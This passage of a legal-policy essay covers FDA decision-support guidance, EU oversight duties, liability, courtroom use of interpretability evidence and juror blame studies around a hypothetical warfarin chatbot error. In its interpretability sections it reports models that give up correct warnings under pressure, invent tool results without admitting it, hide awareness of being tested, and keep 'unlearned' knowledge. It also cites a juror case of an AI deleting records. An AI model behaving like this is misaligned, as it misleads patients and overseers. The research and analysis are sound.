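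FDA also moved time pressure to a different criterion. Under the 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed the third criterion, on recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now considers urgency under independent review. This is more logical, because a doctor with two minutes to decide cannot study the basis for a recommendation. The National Law Review reported that the 6 January text still mentioned urgency under the old heading, and FDA deleted the leftover wording in the 29 January version.

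Covington points out that FDA did not define "time-critical", though FDA's examples help. The new leniency can apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device.

Developers had complained most about the 2022 disclosure demands. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), these seemed "virtually impossible to meet", partly because companies could not tell how much proprietary information they had to reveal. FDA now stresses that developers may find other ways to make independent review possible. It also wants them to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

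FDA's guidance briefly addresses AI and tools for patients, although Covington describes it as silent on both. FDA mentions AI only as one method that a developer might have to describe. It states in one sentence that software giving recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device, then refers to older policies under which it leaves some low-risk software alone.

### Three versions of the warfarin tool

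Suppose a pharmacist enters "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" into a tool, which warns of major bleeding, suggests paracetamol and links to the current drug label. This tool isn't a device. FDA lists drug-interaction notices among its examples of exempt software, and recommends a direct link to a trusted source. But if the tool misses an interaction, the pharmacist sees no link and has no particular reason to look for a source.

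Suppose that the woman on warfarin arrives at a hospital bleeding. Software reads her record and displays a score of 87 with an instruction to reverse the warfarin immediately, but doesn't show what produced the score. FDA would regulate this software as a device. Either the urgency or the missing explanation would be enough, because each prevents the doctor from reviewing the basis for the recommendation. A close example in the guidance is software that estimates the likelihood of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk.

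A general chatbot that answers the woman at home doesn't qualify for the exemption, because she isn't a health professional. But it needs an exemption only if it meets the definition of a device, which depends on whether the company intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

The federal regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. FDA can infer that intent from what they say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it. The law attributes this intention to the company, as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, so nobody has to determine what the chatbot intended.

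A company that sells a chatbot for recipes, computer code and homework has a good argument that it did not intend a medical use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under FDA's authority. The argument is weaker for a dedicated health feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but it also invites users to connect their medical records and get help with recent test results. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI's executives repeated the disclaimer at the feature's wider launch, by which time more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

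The disclaimer is evidence of OpenAI's intent, but design and distribution count too. If a patient uploads a record that lists warfarin and the chatbot approves ibuprofen, the answer is hard to see as anything but treatment advice. FDA has not taken that position publicly, but Scott Winters, the pastor with the pulmonary embolism, has already asked a court to halt Health in ChatGPT pending independent audits (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

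The intended-use test has an odd consequence for the woman on warfarin. An app made to tell patients which painkillers they can take would meet the definition of a device, even if it checked every answer against a database. A general chatbot that guesses without checking may not, because its developer didn't intend it for that purpose.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

The exemption assumes that professionals who can review a recommendation will do so, and will notice when it is wrong. FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, as one reason to doubt this. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

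The experiment closest to the pharmacist's tool is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), in which Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for patients in nine scenarios. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts reduced the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38.3 percentage points, compared with no software. But when the software failed to flag the error, the share who missed it was 33.3 points higher than with no software. False alerts misled 65.8% of the students. Students who had the software seem to have checked less carefully themselves.

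Experience helps radiologists catch wrong suggestions from software, but even the most experienced miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main test were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

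In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed training in AI. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

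In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch the kind of errors they missed in these studies, as a defender of the exemption could argue good explanations would. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points among those who saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older. It fell by 9.1 points among those who also saw highlighted areas of the chest X-ray that were supposed to explain the prediction, a difference small enough to be chance.

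Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some physicians saw the relevant part of the image marked, while others saw comparisons with similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked images were more accurate (92.8% against 85.3%). When it was wrong, the two groups' accuracy was only 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

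None of this settles the question for the pharmacist. Software that analyses X-rays is a device regardless, because it fails the first criterion, and a highlighted patch of lung is much harder to verify than a sentence in a drug label. Outside medicine, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people solving mazes relied less on wrong AI advice when an explanation made the advice easier to check, as a link to the label does. The researchers also planted far more errors than a good drug-interaction tool would make, although rare errors may be harder to catch because users stop expecting them.

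The evidence therefore supports a narrower exemption than the one FDA describes. It is reasonable to trust a professional to review a claim she can verify in a minute, but much less reasonable to assume that a description of training data and validation studies will help her spot one wrong answer. FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review recommendations independently. They could test this by planting errors in the tool and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

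### FDA's proposal to test the software's competence

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with a different emphasis. It covers devices that use AI to produce text or images. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and its comment period closed on 19 October.

FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a first stage of standardised tests, followed by trials under more realistic conditions, such as running the software in a clinic without letting it affect care. FDA would demand more evidence when the software directs or takes action, and when a wrong output could do more harm. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that FDA may rate software for patients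 as riskier because patients cannot check its output. Telling them to talk to their doctor would not make the advice count as less directive.

Such tests would examine something close to functional understanding. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, the proposed tests cover knowledge of drug interactions, where System B would do badly. They also cover whether answers stay the same when a question is reworded, which might reveal System A's weaknesses. FDA would judge both systems by their answers, without trying to read the information inside the systems.

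The proposal might still not cover the chatbot the woman used at home. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA does not say which generative AI functions count as devices.

### The EU's duties of human oversight

European law requires regulated software to let users review its recommendations, whereas in the United States software can avoid regulation by allowing that review. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though a doctor makes the final decision. A version of the pharmacist's tool that reads the patient's record could therefore be exempt in the United States and a device in France.

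The EU's AI Act generally classifies such a device as high-risk if it uses AI and needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

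A hospital in the EU would therefore have to think about who reviews the tool's advice. FDA's exemption does not require this. But if the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan are typical, being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. Giving the pharmacist enough time to review the advice and the authority to reject it might do more.

The EU has also postponed these duties. Its rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

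### How regulatory status affects a lawsuit

The software that the FDA reviewed most thoroughly may be the hardest for an injured American patient to sue over. This is because of pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Most injury claims arise under state law, and under a 1976 statute, a state's safety requirements for a medical device may not differ from or add to the federal ones.

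Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst in his artery during heart surgery. FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review, on which it spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Riegel could not sue by claiming that the design or warnings should have been different. Patients can still bring a "parallel" claim that the company broke a state-law duty that matches a federal requirement.

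Most devices reach the market by an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this review did not block the injury claims in that case, because FDA had assessed equivalence rather than safety. The great majority of AI devices have used this route. Innolitics says one of them is a language-model function from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

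If the emergency bleeding score had premarket approval and injured the woman, she would probably have to prove that its developer violated FDA's requirements. If the score had only 510(k) clearance, she could usually argue that a better design would have saved her. She could make the same argument about the pharmacist's tool or the general chatbot, since FDA imposed no device requirements on either. Pre-emption would not protect a doctor who used the score carelessly, because the statute concerns requirements for devices.

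The case for pre-emption is that a jury should not second-guess experts who have already weighed a device's risks and benefits. That case would be weaker if FDA adopted the idea, in its August paper, of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A patient injured in the first months after approval could lose her claim because of a review that deliberately left some questions open.

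For exempt software, the dispute is more likely to be between the developer and the professional. The developer will say that it gave the pharmacist everything she needed to catch the mistake. American courts often accept a version of this argument for drugs and devices, holding that a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. But the patient can cite the experiments on automation bias and reply that, if developers know many professionals will not catch a wrong answer, unchecked reliance is a foreseeable result of the tool's design.

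Health professionals are telling FDA something similar. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is convincing when the software gives an unexplained score, but less so when a pharmacist could have opened the drug label with one click and did not.

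## Proving what a model understood

The FDA's rules don't require anyone to prove what a model understood. But a legislature could make understanding relevant, as the presumption in Rhode Island's failed bill would have done for claims such as deceit. The woman on warfarin would then want to prove that System A contained the information about bleeding, and System B's developer would want to prove that its system did not. Their experts could start with the chat log and then examine the model's internals, though evidence from inside the model will not always be better.

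### Asking the question again

Both systems told her that ibuprofen is safe, so their answers don't show any difference between them. Even a correct answer would be weak evidence of understanding, because a model can repeat a sentence from a drug leaflet without being able to apply it to another patient.

Her expert would learn more by asking again in different words. One version might use a brand name for warfarin, another come from a nurse, and another mention a stomach ulcer. System A would give the warning in many of these, while System B would give it only by luck. The expert has to avoid giving the answer away, because System B can also write a convincing warning if the question is "Why is ibuprofen dangerous with warfarin?"

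The expert could also try to talk System A out of its answer, as in the test from *Why LLMs Give In* (2026). The tester asks a chatbot a medical question plainly, then tells it that its answer is wrong, sometimes citing a made-up study or guideline. If System A gave the warning and then withdrew it under this pressure, it probably had the information all along.

Small changes in a test's format can distort its results. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that adding an "I don't know" option made almost every model's answers less stable, even though the models rarely chose it. System B's failure to say "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence that it knew the answer.

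A score no better than chance, like the one System B's developer could use to rebut Rhode Island's presumption, is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a very small model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them wrong. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", so it answered "yes" every time and scored exactly 50%. But the probability of "yes" was usually higher for the valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. System B's developer would have to show that its chatbot was guessing, and not just giving the same answer every time.

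### Trying unfamiliar cases

The most direct test of functional understanding is a case that is new to the system. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that people use the concept of understanding as a quick way to identify whom they can trust. To test for it, they ask someone to explain a principle, consider what would happen if the facts were different, or deal with a hard case. Someone who gets perfect exam marks may still fail these tests.

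Exams work fairly well for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may go wrong in ways that no person would. It uses the word "potemkin" for cases where a model correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person but can't use the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

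"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. Their failure rate for recognising examples was 55% on a scale where random guessing scores 100%, which means they got about 28% of those questions wrong. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these rates are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026. The method is still useful because it shows why an expert should test whether System A can apply the rule about blood thinners as well as recite it.

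Models can also follow a process correctly without identifying what caused the result. In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models simulated the steps of a system with 75.3% to 96.0% accuracy, but did worse at identifying which conditions caused a result. Their most common mistake was naming too many conditions. A chatbot with this weakness might blame the woman's bleed on the warfarin, the ibuprofen and the sore back.

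The expert could invent a painkiller, say that it stops platelets from sticking together, and ask whether a patient on warfarin can take it. No leaflet mentions the drug, so a correct warning would be good evidence that the system can apply the principle. A wrong answer would prove less, because System A might have learned the fact about ibuprofen by rote, and that fact alone would have let it warn the patient in the case.

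### The model's explanations and written reasoning

If the expert asks System A why it said that ibuprofen was safe, an explanation full of correct pharmacology would show that System A has the information when it answers this question, but not that the information played any part in its earlier answer. The chatbot "confession" that Robert Starbuck cites against Google has the same weakness. System B might give an equally confident explanation with made-up pharmacology.

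*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains private information about the correctness of its answers. On questions chosen to isolate such information, internal activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual subjects and none for mathematics. Even an honest report from a chatbot would therefore give a court little private information about whether its answers were correct.

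Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If System A wrote in its log that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding but that the user wanted a short reply, the woman would have nearly all the evidence she needed. If System B wrote that the combination was "probably fine", that would be consistent with a guess. But if there is nothing about bleeding in the log, the model may still have had that information. Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable record. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through it as they improve.

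### Looking for the information inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers look for patterns in the activations, called features, that correspond to particular things. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this research to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has a concept if one feature connects different descriptions of the same thing, as when "warfarin" and its brand names activate the same feature. It grasps the facts if it connects concepts correctly and keeps track of changes, for example by connecting the combination of warfarin and ibuprofen to bleeding. It understands a principle, such as the rule that drugs which impair platelets are dangerous with blood thinners, if a compact mechanism covers many facts. Only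 the second level is necessary for System A to have known that combining warfarin with ibuprofen is dangerous.

The best evidence of what a feature does comes from changing it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When Anthropic forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's answers. An expert could similarly strengthen or suppress a bleeding-risk feature in System A and see whether the answer about ibuprofen changed.

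There is also some evidence that models represent whole situations. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and when they edited the activations to change those positions, its choice of moves changed accordingly. But these representations can be badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi directions in New York. It nearly always proposed legal turns, yet the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and it handled detours poorly.

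Beckmann and Queloz think it is increasingly hard to defend the deflationary view that language models only match superficial patterns. They also accept that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude shortcuts in the same model. Proving that System A has a bleeding-risk feature therefore would not settle why it answered as it did, because a shortcut such as "common painkillers are safe" might have produced the answer.

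A probe, a simple statistical classifier that learns to read one fact from a model's activations, needs fewer resources. Villuri and colleagues trained one on the model that always said yes and tested it on logical structures absent from its training examples. The probe scored the valid conclusion above a corrupted one in about 96% of comparisons.

Comparing the probe with the model's yes-or-no probabilities can help explain a failure. If the probe finds the right verdict but the probabilities don't reflect it, the information never reached the output. Villuri and colleagues call this concealment, though the term doesn't imply a motive. If the probabilities also reflect the right verdict, the model's cut-off between yes and no is wrong. If neither reflects the right verdict, the model probably lacks the information, at least in a form that a simple probe can read. System A might have either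 of the first two problems, and a jury should hear that neither is a decision to mislead a patient.

Probes are less convincing when a model writes free text, as it did for the woman, instead of answering yes or no. Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted whether free text was correct at least as well as a probe did. An expert who claims to have found hidden knowledge may therefore have found only clues that anyone could see in the answer.

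System B's developer may also have tried to remove some medical information, perhaps to stop people asking about overdoses, and apparently removed the warning along with it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. If the same happened to System B, it would appear ignorant of the warning in every conversation but still contain it.

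### Translating activations into text

Lawyers would find a plain-English account of what a model was "thinking" much more convenient. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to produce one. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together and score better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

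Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on problems similar to the one in the warfarin case. They gave the model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. When the model made up a result without admitting it, some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". If a similar phrase turned up for System A's answer, it would be the best evidence so far of something like a lie. However, the test's results varied greatly between training runs.

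In their other experiment, the researchers looked at why a model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed, then asked another model to judge from the description alone whether the square had caused the mistake. Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

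That is a serious limitation for a court, which needs to know whether the answer would have been different without the information about bleeding. The more reliable way to find out is to change the input and run the model again, as they did for their check.

The descriptions can also be specific to an answer and still wrong about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to compare true accounts of an activation with false ones. The true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But against a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the true account won only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the case of the woman on warfarin, the outcome might depend on a single claim, such as "the model recognises the bleeding risk".

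Further training does not necessarily solve this problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that under the standard training method, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. It proposes a different method that limits the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

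### How reliable interpretability is

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

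A monitor only has to flag suspicious activity for someone to investigate, and false alarms take up some staff time. A court would use the same tool to decide what one answer meant, perhaps years later, with someone's money or reputation at stake.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread early evidence as showing that neurons were hopelessly tangled. If he is right, experts will find it much easier to check each other's claims about System A, though they will still have to show which neurons produced the answer about ibuprofen.

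The most basic worry is that a method may find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several popular methods, including probes, can produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. An expert who claims to have found the bleeding risk inside System A should therefore run the same analysis on a random network and on System B. If the analysis finds the risk there too, its result for System A is worthless as evidence.

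### Whether a court would admit the evidence

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to ensure that expert evidence is reliable and relevant, and listed factors they may consider. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now expressly requires the party offering the expert to show that the expert more likely than not used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case.

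| *Daubert* factor | Reworded questions and new cases | Probes and text translations |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, with access to the same model | Yes, but only with access to its activations |
| Peer review and publication | Extensive | Growing, but much of the work is new |
| Known error rate and standards | The expert can measure how often answers vary | Known for some models and tasks, with no agreed standards |
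| General acceptance | Accepted as evidence of what a model can do | Disputed as evidence of why it gave one answer |

Tests of behaviour should usually pass. The main difficulty is fit, because the expert must test the model that answered the woman, with the same instructions and earlier conversation. Developers often replace models within months, so her lawyers should ask early for an order to preserve the one she used.

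Evidence from inside the model would face more resistance because the methods are changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of a recent tool for reading a model's concepts, because noisy data had corrupted the original's results. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. That caveat is good research practice, but opposing counsel would certainly use it to challenge the evidence.

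A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). A psychologist accused of healthcare fraud offered brain scans to show he was telling the truth about his billing. The court upheld their exclusion, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. His expert also admitted he could not say whether any particular answer was truthful. An expert testifying about System A could have the same two problems.

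A jury can't judge how likely the expert is to be right in this case from a good laboratory error rate alone, because the answer also depends on how often the warning is active when the system answers wrongly. Suppose a probe is correct nine times out of ten, and the warning is active inside System A in one out of five of its wrong answers. If the probe indicates that the warning was active, there is a 69% chance that it was. That satisfies the ordinary civil test but probably not the stricter "clear and convincing" test that applies to Starbuck's claim. If the warning is active in only one out of twenty wrong answers, the chance falls to 32%. Nobody knows the true proportion for any commercial chatbot.

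A judge might reasonably admit internal evidence to support behavioural tests that reach the same conclusion, but exclude it when an expert offers it alone to prove what System A "knew" at that moment. California's state courts, which are handling the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, may be harder to persuade because they require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted. English civil courts have no equivalent list. The judge decides whether expert evidence is reasonably necessary and then how much weight to give it.

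### Why consciousness is different

Researchers can measure how well they detect functional understanding by using models whose contents they know. Bazzani and Mossing, for instance, used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. With enough such work, courts could eventually have reliable evidence that a system contained a particular piece of information.

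No accepted test exists for conscious understanding, and it's hard to see how anyone could calibrate one. Researchers have no machine that everyone agrees is conscious, so they can't calculate how often a test would miss consciousness. Behaviour doesn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can describe a pharmacist's worry about warfarin whether or not it feels anything.

People who disagree about what consciousness is will interpret evidence from inside a model differently. Anthropic describes a "mental workspace" in Claude that contains thoughts missing from its output. According to one prominent theory, people are conscious of information when a workspace in the brain makes it widely available, so a supporter might take Anthropic's finding as a sign of experience. Searle would reply that a program can have any structure and still understand nothing. An expert could testify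 about what the workspace contains without taking a side in this dispute.

*Operational Agency* assumes that AI systems lack consciousness, but its method would work even if that assumption were wrong. A judge could leave the question open and exclude testimony about whether System A felt anything, since no reliable method supports a claim either way.

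## How mock jurors divide blame when an AI system is involved

A judge can exclude testimony about whether System A felt anything, but jurors may still blame the chatbot as they would blame a person. In an American negligence trial, the jury often decides what percentage of the fault belongs to each side. It cannot give the chatbot a share, so jurors who blame the chatbot have to assign that blame to someone else or drop it. Researchers have given mock jurors invented cases to find out what they do.

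### Letting people blame the AI, then ruling it out

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four cases. In the first, a scammer used a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In the second, a man with kidney disease followed a chatbot's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel after an editor uploaded it. In the fourth, an AI system deleted a shop's records while fixing a neighbour's website. Each victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used the AI system and the company that had built and deployed it.

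Participants first had to pass a short course on legal fault, which covered carelessness, causation and foreseeability. In one practice question, a thief stole a pensioner's benefits. The theft could not have happened if the pensioner had died before retiring, but he was not at fault because staying alive is not careless.

The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
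2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Participants divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law turns percentages into money. They divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so more often for the leaked novel (39.6% of answers) and the deleted records (37.1%) than for the kidnapping (15.6%) and the diet (9.5%), where the company had not contributed to the harm. The diet case looks most like the warfarin case, but its chatbot gave safe advice and told people with kidney disease to see a doctor. The 9.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how jurors would treat a chatbot that gave dangerous advice.

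Some participants treated the AI system as independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no separate fault in the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the system 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

### Where the AI system's share went

Three participants divided the fault for the leaked novel the same way in the first phase, but in different ways once they could no longer blame the AI system.

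| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100%, so the victim's 10% became 10/85, or about 12%. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's.

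Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. They measure this in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take the AI system's whole share, so the second and third participants' answers both count as leaks. The proportional measure allows the other parties' shares to rise in proportion, so only the third participant's answer counts. Of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, 73% leaked blame on the absolute measure and 27% on the proportional measure.

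The right measure depends on what the deployer should be liable for. If the law treats a chatbot like an employee, the deployer takes on the chatbot's whole share of the fault, just as a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45% in *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021). But in ordinary negligence a company is liable only for its own carelessness, so the proportional measure is the fairer test of whether jurors went wrong. Even the 27% may partly reflect jurors changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still available.

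The woman on warfarin has more to lose from leakage than these victims did, because she was also the user. Suppose her loss is $100,000, and a juror wants to assign 20% of the fault to her, 60% to the company and 20% to the chatbot. She recovers $80,000 if the company takes the chatbot's share, $75,000 if the juror scales up the other two shares proportionally, and $60,000 if she takes all of the chatbot's share. In some states, which bar claimants who are at least half to blame, a woman who started at 35% could recover nothing, because the chatbot's 20% would bring her to 55%.

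Telling participants about such rules in the third phase made little difference. Only 3.9% of their answers crossed a threshold that changed who would be paid, compared with 2.3% among people who had not learned about the threshold. Those who crossed it and explained why tended to offer new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money. One described lowering the victim's fault from 50% to 49% as "a small adjustment", though it was just enough to save his claim.

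Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely adopt joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect all the damages from either one. This would help a patient whose careless adviser had no money, but not the woman who asked the chatbot herself, because her case has no second defendant and her own share of the blame would still reduce her damages.

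### Whether people blame an AI because it seems to have a mind

At the end of the experiment, participants rated the AI systems they use in daily life. Two questions covered agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and two covered experience (feeling pain and pleasure). People who saw more agency in AI assigned only slightly more fault to the AI systems in the cases, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 is a perfect match), and the correlation for experience was 0.11. Both results are compatible with no relationship, and the sample was large enough to make a correlation above 0.3 unlikely.

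So jurors who think of ChatGPT as having a mind may not be much more inclined to blame it. But the questions were about AI in general, not about whether the AI system in the case understood what it was doing. Two thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about experience, so there was little variation to compare with blame. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree and had just learned a legal definition of fault. They read a paragraph about each case, whereas real jurors would listen to witnesses and argue with each other.

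The link is stronger when researchers ask about the AI system that did the harm. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) showed 180 people cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. The more agency or experience people saw in the system, the more responsibility they gave it (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39) and the less they gave the company (−0.19 and −0.23). The AI system's average share was still only about 8%. Joo then varied how human the AI seemed, in one experiment by giving it a name, hobbies and a dog, and again found that seeing a mind in it increased the blame it received.

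A trial over System A could resemble Joo's experiments more than Nguyen's, because lawyers might spend days on what that particular chatbot "knew". The woman's lawyers would hope this made jurors angry with the company, but it could make them angry with the chatbot instead, and some of that blame might then extend to her. No participants in these experiments were told what information a system contained, so it is hard to say which reaction would be stronger.

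### Blaming the nearest human

If a pharmacist reads out the chatbot's answer, she may take the blame that jurors cannot place on the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest human is often the easiest to sue, and observers can easily see that the person failed to step in.

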